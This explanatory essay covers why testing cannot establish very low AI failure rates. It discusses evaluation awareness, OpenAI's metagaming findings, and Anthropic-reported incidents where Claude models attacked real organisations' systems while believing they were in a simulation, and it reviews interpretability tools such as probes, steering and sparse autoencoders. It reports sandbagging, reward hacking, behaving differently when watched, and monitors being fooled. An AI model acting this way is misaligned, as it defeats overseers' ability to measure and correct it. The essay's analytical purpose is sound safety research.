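The researchers then used 30% of the rephrased questions to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This is easier than predicting real use, because they divided the questions at random and so had already measured other wordings of most of the questions in the 70%. The 70% was also only about twice as large as the set they had measured.

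Importance sampling works only if the unsafe copy misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare failure that the copy almost never produces, the samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low. The smallest estimates are also impossible to check. One was 5 in a trillion, but 10,000 ordinary samples without a harmful answer show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and activations, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering. They used another model to judge which answers were harmful, and that model can make mistakes.

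Even so, a company with access to its own model could use this to learn much more from each test. The most demanding claims would still require too many tests. Ruling out more than one failure a year takes 1.1 trillion clean conversations, and a twentyfold reduction would lower that to about 55 billion. The reduction could be greater for rarer failures, but nobody could confirm this by ordinary sampling.

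### Do several safeguards multiply?

A company that can't show that one AI model is safe enough might have a second model check every answer from the first. If each model misses one in 1,000 dangerous cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Modest tests can measure each model's rate, so the company seems to have established a very low combined failure rate.

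Aircraft engineers had the same idea. They asked separate teams to write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on each output, so that the system would fail only if at least two of the three were wrong. Butler and Finelli worked out what this could achieve. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together with a probability of about

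3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

If the versions fail independently, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. If they don't, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To find the actual probability, engineers have to measure how often two versions fail together. Such joint failures are extremely rare, so measuring their rate would again take centuries.

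Experiments with programs written by separate teams found that using several versions did help, but much less than independent failures would imply. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even when teams never communicate, their programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Suppose 1% of requests are confusing, two AI models each fail independently on 10% of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each model then fails on 1 request in 1,000 overall, and both fail together on 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the 1 in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

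AI models from the same company are likely to be less independent than programs by separate teams, since they often share training data and methods. The company therefore can't simply multiply the two models' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. A second model is still a useful safeguard, and in the example it catches 90% of the first model's failures.

### Events that happen once

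The argument so far assumes that we can test an AI system on a sample of the situations it will face, but some of the decisions that people may hand to AI systems will occur only once. The first time a government lets a model manage its electricity grid during a war, there will be no earlier wars of that kind to test it on. If the government could run a million simulations without a failure, the rule of three would give a very small upper bound on the failure rate in the simulation, but more runs wouldn't make the simulation any more like the war.

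When harms can be undone, people can often manage without knowing the failure rate in advance, because they can learn from the first failures what testing couldn't show them. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o within days of releasing its sycophantic update. Waymo can change its software after its cars drive past a school bus. Commercial aviation has become very safe partly because investigators study each crash and engineers then fix the cause.

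This approach doesn't work if the first failure is the catastrophe. If a chatbot helps somebody release a dangerous virus, the company can withdraw the model but not the virus. A clean record is less reassuring here than it is for car crashes, because a system with this kind of fault looks just like a safe one until it fails. A staged rollout limits how many people encounter a fault early on, but one conversation with a user in the first 1% may be enough to cause the disaster.

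Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the wider system so that nothing depends on ultra-reliable software. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. A plant that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate and redundant protection. An AI company could likewise keep a model away from irreversible actions, or require a person to approve them. It would then only have to show that the model's remaining failures are rare enough to accept, a claim that tests can support.

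## What if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested?

Calculations of how much testing a company needs usually assume that its model behaves the same way in test conversations as in real ones. Suppose instead that a chatbot gives dangerous help in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations, but never when something in the conversation reveals that it is a test. If 95% of test conversations contain such a clue, the chatbot gives dangerous help in only 1 of every 20,000 test conversations. A test of a million conversations would find about 50 such cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37 to 66 per million, although the true rate in real use is 1,000 per million. With 100 million test conversations, the interval would be ten times narrower, but the estimate would still be about one-twentieth of the true rate.

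A larger sample reduces sampling error but not this error, because the additional conversations contain the same clues that they are tests. More varied questions may not help either, since the chatbot could answer the same question differently in a test and in real use if the surrounding text differs. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested.

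### What good behaviour in a test can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, like the one with the two medical instruments that always agreed in the available data. The argument starts from an evaluation regime E, which is a testing procedure that lets testers observe a model in a finite set of interactions. A hypothesis θ is a complete account of how the model would act in every possible interaction, including those outside the test. Each hypothesis implies a policy

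π_θ(a | h, z)

which is the probability of an action a, given the interaction so far, h, and a signal, z. The signal can be anything available to the model that is statistically related to whether a test is under way, such as exam-style wording or a lack of typing errors. The relationship doesn't have to be strong, and the model needs no concept of a test.

Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under E if they give the same probability to every set of results D that the test could produce:

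P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

The theorem assumes that testers observe only finitely many interactions, that some of the possible policies depend on z, and that at least two hypotheses agree about everything that happens in the test but disagree about what happens elsewhere. According to the theorem, no analysis of the test results can then determine which of those hypotheses is true. Good behaviour in the test shows only that the model belongs to a class of models that behave well under test conditions, only some of which behave well everywhere.

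The probability of any interaction in the test is the product of the probabilities of the testers' messages and the model's responses. If two policies respond identically to everything that occurs in the test, this product is the same for both, so their results have the same distribution however many are collected.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into lava. Every test layout has blue guardrails. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another does so only where there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The second agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, but an agent could also use a cue like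 the guardrails strategically, to pursue a different aim outside the test, and its test results would look the same.

### How much does the theorem assume?

Santos-Grueiro's theorem depends mainly on the assumption that two hypotheses agree in the test and disagree elsewhere. Anyone who accepts that assumption has almost accepted the conclusion. The assumption can hold without any test-related signal, as it did for the two instruments. The signal explains why more tests of the same kind don't help. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

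The policy can be fairly simple, because it only has to respond to one feature of its input, and language models respond to context all the time. Santos-Grueiro also showed that ordinary training methods can make a small language model behave differently depending on whether its instructions indicate a test. Such models are therefore possible, but this result doesn't show that companies produce them by accident.

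The theorem also can't tell us how probable such a model is. Suppose that before testing, a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its model behaves well everywhere, an 8% chance that it misbehaves in 1% of all conversations, and a 2% chance that it misbehaves only outside tests. If the model then gets through 1,000 test conversations without misbehaving, the company can practically rule out the second possibility, because a model that misbehaves in 1% of conversations would pass only about once in 23,000 attempts. The other two kinds of model were certain to pass, so the odds between them are still 90 to 2. Testing has reduced the chance of a bad model from 10% to about 2.2%, but more tests of the same kind can't reduce it much further.

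A test is more informative when it is harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between tests and real use, and I is the information, measured in nats, that the context carries about whether the interaction is a test. If the context carries no such information, I is 0 and the model must behave the same way in both.

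Suppose half of all interactions are tests, and the best possible guesser could tell which ones 51% of the time. Then I is about 0.0002 and V is at most 0.02. An error of up to two percentage points may be tolerable for a thumbs-up rate, but the same limit would allow a model that never causes a catastrophe in tests to cause one in 2% of real uses. To keep the difference below one in a million, the best possible guesser must be right no more than 50.00005% of the time. Checking even one guesser's accuracy that precisely would take about a trillion interactions.

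### Can models recognise tests?

Current models are much better than chance at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test is rated more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

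*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer tests and real conversations from more sources. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest scored highest, so models released since then may well do better. But these scores don't show whether models are catching up with people, because the new transcripts differ from the old ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 on the new ones.

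The wording of the question also affects the result. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because using the same questions for every model could lower the AUC by as much as 0.08. They treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models would recognise a test without being asked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified.

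Models sometimes bring up testing unprompted. OpenAI studied this in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (March 2026). In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The paper applies the term to a model reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor its answer, when this is not part of the scenario. In one example, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would expose its way round the requirements.

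The researchers studied a stage in the training of the reasoning model o3 that rewarded success at difficult tasks, before any safety training. They gave the model scenarios designed to reveal misbehaviour. During this stage, the share of responses in which the model identified the scenario in its reasoning as a test of its behaviour rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such scenarios. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the trend, because metagaming also became more common in a scenario where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

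Incentives also affected how often the model reasoned about the evaluation. In one scenario, the model learned that a high score on a test would prevent its release, and this reasoning became much more common during training. There was no such increase when a low score would prevent its release instead.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses, though the two samples came from different models.

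### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra therefore distinguishes metagaming, which is reasoning about the test, from oversight gaming, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently.

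Researchers can't determine whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by comparing responses that mention a test with responses that don't, because the most artificial scenarios may produce both more mentions and better behaviour. They get better evidence by changing the model's written reasoning, for example by inserting a sentence about being tested, and letting the model continue from there.

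*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reviews other work and reports mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentions of a test had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved. Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety test, and Schoen and colleagues found that they reduced covert misbehaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) increased or reduced test awareness by altering models' activations directly. This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change differed between models.

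A company can't correct its test results by assuming that a model always behaves better when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's scenario where a high score would prevent release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of responses between the end of the training stage and o3's release, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

In another scenario, which tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether safety training had taught the model to behave well regardless of who was checking, or whether the model still acted on expectations about oversight without writing them down.

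A model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to use a harmless programming convention more often in situations that looked like tests. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from its reasoning, but it still used the convention 7 percentage points more often in those situations. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. Heidari and colleagues found activity inside six open models that distinguished test prompts from real ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The strength of this activity had little to do with whether a response mentioned a test.

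These uncertainties affect how outside evaluators interpret good results. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, whether its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) because the model so often said it was being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. After examining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It argued that tests before release can't settle this without deep access to a company's internal systems.

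### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also treat a real situation as a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of this general kind. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

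In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic explained that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, was more critical. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers made that evidence clearer and reran the model from points in the transcript. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

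This experiment suggests that the model's stated belief was not the main reason for its behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

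A model can learn in training to mistake real situations for tests. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that usually assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. Even if models rarely make this mistake in real use, it can affect many conversations. In OpenAI's comparison of real and simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 mistook about 5% of the real ones for evaluations. At a billion conversations a day, that would be over 50 million mistakes daily. These mistakes do no harm if the model is more careful when it thinks it is being tested, but they could do a lot of harm if it assumes that nothing it does in a test has consequences.

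Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed that its models were capable of such serious misbehaviour. Its researchers later recreated parts of the situation in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The newer models might behave better if the systems were real, but another simulation can't easily show whether they would.

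The false belief that the environment was simulated also misled one of the monitors that Anthropic tried on the original transcripts. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with about half when it could not.

### Would more realistic tests help?

The obvious remedy is to remove the clues that reveal a test, and some are easy to remove. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that deleting certain instructions about the model's own thinking eliminated signs of awareness, even in capable models. It also found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Adding believable names, dates and documents to a strange request may therefore do little to reduce awareness.

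Tests for serious misbehaviour are hard to make plausible because they have to give the model an opportunity to misbehave. To find out whether a model would disable its own monitoring, for example, a tester has to create a scenario in which it can. Ordinary users rarely give a model that opportunity, so its presence suggests a test.

Companies can instead draw their tests from real conversations, as OpenAI does when it simulates a model's deployment. Models find these tests much harder to recognise than traditional ones, but each conversation still contains text written by an earlier model, which may be a clue. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a conversation and then judge whether it was a test. The models' judgements still depended on which company's model had written the original. This clue is probably weaker when a company tests a new version of its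 chatbot on conversations from an older version.

Replaying old conversations also won't show how a new model handles a power that the old one never had, such as approving payments. Testers can add a payment tool to an old conversation, but they have to invent the rest of the situation and may introduce new clues that it is a test.

### When real use is the test

An A/B test on live users avoids these problems because its conversations are ordinary use and contain no information about whether they belong to the experiment. If the new model chats with 1% of users for two weeks, it can't behave better just for the experiment. For uses like those in the experiment, Santos-Grueiro's limit on V is zero.

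A model could still behave differently after the experiment ends. It often has access to the date, and later conversations may mention its full release. If its behaviour depended on either, a two-week experiment would miss the change. Continued monitoring could catch it, and the company could also keep some users on the old model for comparison.

Behaviour that depends on being monitored is harder to detect. OpenAI warns that if a model behaves well mainly because its reasoning assumes that someone is watching, it may behave well only where that assumption seems true. For example, a customer with sensitive data may not allow the AI company to store conversations, and the model could infer that nobody will check them. A live experiment that relies on stored conversations would miss these cases. The company could analyse the conversations on the customer's own systems, but only if the customer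 agrees.

Live experiments also expose real people to whatever the model does. A company can reasonably run one to compare how two models draft emails, but not to find out whether a new model would misuse control of a power station.

Most importantly, a live experiment can include only situations that have already arisen. Santos-Grueiro's theorem still applies if E is all the real use of a model up to today, because that is also a finite set of interactions. One hypothesis might be that the model will always follow its instructions, and another that it will follow them until it has enough control over a computer network to prevent anyone from shutting it down. If nobody has ever given a model that much control, both hypotheses fit all the evidence so far, and another billion ordinary conversations would not change the odds between them.

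This argument need not rule out trusting a surgeon, even though a surgeon might behave perfectly for twenty years and then abuse a promotion. Hospitals have seen many surgeons gain responsibility, so they have some idea how well a good record predicts later behaviour. AI companies have much less experience of giving models more power. They also have a specific reason for concern, because OpenAI found that o3's reasoning turned to grading and oversight more often as training rewarded it for solving difficult tasks.

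Companies can gain some of this experience by extending a model's powers gradually. A firm could let a model manage one unimportant server, randomly choose which maintenance jobs it handles alone, and compare the results with those of jobs an engineer supervises. If the model does well, the firm could add more servers while keeping the ability to take back control. Each step adds a record of how the model behaves in a new situation. However, no earlier step can include the first time the firm loses the ability to take back control.

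## How far can evidence from inside a model be trusted today?

Two models may have behaved identically so far even though only one of them would hand back control of a firm's network. Their internal workings might differ, and interpretability tools can sometimes detect such a difference. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that had been through training meant to make them forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Such training lowers a model's score on a quiz about the subject, whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely stopped using it. Shone and Dunlap studied the models' neurons and concluded that most of the training methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

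Here the tools revealed something that the quiz could not. But the firm has to compare behavioural tests with the tools that exist now, which are incomplete and sometimes give wrong results.

### Detecting a concept

The simplest of these tools is a probe. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as true statements and lies. They run the model on each example and record its activations h at one layer, which is one of the successive stages of the network's computation. Then they fit a formula that converts the activations into a probability:

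P(property | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h; b is a constant; and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers test the probe on examples they didn't use to fit it.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the open model Qwen 2.5 7B's assessments of 400 medical messages with the output of a probe on its activations. Doctors had judged that 144 of the messages contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. When asked to assess each message, the model flagged 65 of these, or 45%. The probe ranked a randomly chosen hazardous message above a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

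The gap is smaller than it sounds, because it is the difference between a ranking score and a detection rate. Measured by accuracy on all 400 messages, the probe scored 96% and the model's answers 70%, a difference of 26 points. The grading software also searched for set phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed answers that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". With better grading, the model caught 73% of the hazards.

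The way the researchers assembled the messages may also explain some of the probe's success. A doctor wrote half of them for the study, and 66% of those contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real messages in the other half. A classifier that could detect only which half a message came from would be right about 80% of the messages. The probe did better, so it must have detected something more. But it did almost as well at the first of the model's 28 layers as at the best one, so much of what it detected may have been in the wording of the messages.

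A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe also finds only the property that somebody chose to label.

### Taking the activations apart

Researchers who don't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into parts without any labels. It represents each activation h as a mixture of a few "features" from a long list, and then tries to rebuild h from them. If ĥ is the rebuilt version and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, training minimises

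‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "recipes with chocolate".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues now think they measured their progress badly. They could show that newer autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately, but they didn't know how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. They learned more from trying the autoencoders' features on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built from a few features would cope better than an ordinary probe with data unlike its training examples, but this was mostly false.

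Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons directly. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and thinks that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have extended their original job. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

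Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. About 2–4% of the neuron halves remain unexplained. In a model with a million neurons, the same share would be at least 40,000 halves, and nobody could assume they were unimportant.

A description of a neuron is useful only if it predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and describe each one. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because the description "mentions of Colorado" would pass even if the neuron also responded to several neighbouring states.

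In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the neuron's activity with what the judge expected from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Weak activity is harder to describe but seems to matter less. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in each run increased the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. As in an A/B test, though, a small change in the average could occur alongside large changes in a few unusual cases.

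What activates a neuron can also differ from what the neuron does. In their first paper on the subject, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. They found its effect with the J-lens, a tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. This tool is still changing too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy measurements had distorted some of its readings, and offer a version that excludes most of those measurements.

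In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could be used to detect harmful text without training anything on labelled examples. They picked neurons whose descriptions suggested harmful content. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. A company that already has good labels is probably better off with a probe.

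Neurons were also useful for finding behaviours that nobody had labelled. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and the differences helped an auditor discover what the retraining had secretly taught the model. AI companies could do the same, because they usually still have the previous version of their model. However, researchers had planted the hidden behaviours in these experiments, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than a fault that develops by accident.

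### Changing behaviour from the inside

Steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs, can show whether the model uses the information that a probe detects. It might also correct mistakes. Basu and colleagues tried to make models catch the hazards they had missed without losing the ones they had caught. They used Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts.

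| Model and change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 sparse-autoencoder features fixed at chosen levels | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

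Switching off Steerling's hazard concepts had about the same effect as switching off random ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Almost all of its concepts were close to inactive on these messages, and Basu and colleagues think the model mostly processes information through other pathways. Even a model designed to be readable may hardly use the parts that people can read.

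Changing the sparse-autoencoder features altered none of the model's answers, although thousands of the features were statistically associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A fault in the set-up could also explain a result of exactly zero, and Twyman's law is a reason to check for one, as it is in A/B tests. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so using one should normally alter at least a few answers. This autoencoder was also weak, because it was trained only on the 400 messages.

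The steering vectors did best. Each was the average activation for hazards Qwen had caught minus the average for those it had missed. The stronger one raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 out of 144. Even this result may be optimistic, since the researchers calculated the vectors from the same cases they were trying to correct, and the comparison doesn't count any extra false alarms on harmless messages.

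Simpler ways of changing a model's behaviour often work better than intervening on its internals. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that prompting, or telling the model what to do, changed its behaviour more effectively than any internal method they tested. Finetuning, or further training, came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Shone and Dunlap report better results for neurons, which steered models about as well as methods that need training. Still, a company that only wants to change a model's behaviour has little reason to start with its internals.

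Steering is more valuable when an instruction can't achieve the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, a surprising improvement. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues recount, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Telling the model that it was not in a test might instead have made it more suspicious.

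The 8% result shows that the original 0% was not reassuring. It does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and any change to the activations can have side effects, as random vectors did in the sycophancy experiments.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026), from Anthropic, presents a method for describing a model's activations in ordinary English. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's plainer summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains why the second copy is necessary. Nobody knows what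 an activation really encodes, so researchers can't score the description directly, but they can measure how well the second copy rebuilds the original from it.

They report the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture:

share captured = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many texts. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The systems in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. If a plan to conceal a mistake accounted for only 1% of the variation, a description could leave it out and still score almost as well.

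The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the passage. They found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Researchers can't check statements about the model's own reasoning this way, and these patterns may not hold for such statements.

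Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for other evidence that a description is right. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its reply in Russian, as though the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

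They have also tested whether changing a description changes behaviour. When the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse and had the second copy convert the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They then shifted the model's activations along the difference between the two. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

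The method can detect signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when the model doesn't say so in writing. The researchers took 50 words or word fragments from each of the model's responses and checked whether the description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of responses showed such signs, compared with 4% in ordinary coding conversations. In 7 of those 10 sets, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The signs also tended to become less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the signs reflect real suspicion.

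However, the method missed some suspicion that the model had written down. In a test where the model could commit blackmail, its written reasoning mentioned evaluation more often than the descriptions did. The sampled words were often far from the relevant sentence, and even descriptions of neighbouring words didn't mention evaluation. A company that finds no suspicion in the descriptions therefore can't conclude that there was none.

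In a harder trial, the researchers had an AI auditor investigate why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Other researchers had secretly trained the model to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. With the descriptions, the auditor could find the cause without seeing any of the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not why the model added it.

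Success depended on reading the right layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had found the relevant features. When they tried a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not the scoring errors behind them. A company auditing a new model wouldn't have an earlier study to help it choose a layer.

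### The same problems on the inside

Researchers validate all of these tools on samples, so the arithmetic of rare failures applies to them too. If a probe catches all 300 known examples of deception, then by the rule of three it might still miss 1% of such cases. It may miss many more cases of real deception, because researchers often get their examples by instructing a model to lie, and a model that deceives people for its own purposes may not produce the same activations.

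Distribution shift has already caused one tool to fail. In an earlier audit of the secretly trained Haiku model, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained without the documents describing the scoring errors. A company looking for an unknown fault can't be sure that it has included the right documents in the training data.

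Companies put great effort into shaping what a model writes and usually much less into shaping its activations, which gives internal evidence one advantage over behavioural evidence. They could lose this advantage by training the model against the tools that read its activations. If a company keeps adjusting a model until a deception probe no longer flags it, the result may be an honest model or one whose deception the probe can't detect. The same problem arises when a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings and then judges it by those ratings.

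Some researchers hoped that interpretability would avoid the weaknesses of behavioural tests. A deceptive model could give testers the answers they wanted, but it would have much more trouble faking its internal processes. Amodei wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers might understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, once believed that this research was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 Nanda rejected the argument for this view because it holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Nanda thinks neither approach is likely to provide something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe from AI systems far more capable than people.

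One of Nanda's reasons is that proving something is absent is very hard. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception have good evidence that the model can deceive people, but if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong layer or used a tool that couldn't represent the mechanism. To rule deception out, they would need to know how much of the model they had understood and whether the rest was big enough to contain such a mechanism.

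One reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. This would work if the part was useful by itself and they really understood it. Nanda doubts they would really understand it. For example, the exact strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features can carry information that the features' names don't convey. And even if every small part made sense, thousands of them together might still do something unexpected.

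Nanda is not very confident about this forecast, partly because AI systems may soon do much of the research. The argument is also about very high reliability. A tool that misses one fault in five cannot guarantee safety, but it can still find faults that testers have overlooked.

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

This more modest standard led to the change at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that an almost complete account of a network still seemed far out of reach, but that partial understanding had already proved useful. They now choose tasks where they can measure success, such as stopping a model from recognising a test, and try simple methods first. They don't argue that everyone should abandon the more ambitious work, which they accept might succeed with more time.

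Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems have now done real harm. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' computers, investigators wanted to know why the models had done this. A transcript of the models' actions and written reasoning could give only part of the explanation.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide. When a model has to write out its intermediate steps, people can check them, but a model that can do the same steps internally may write only the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and also cites GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques,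 and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

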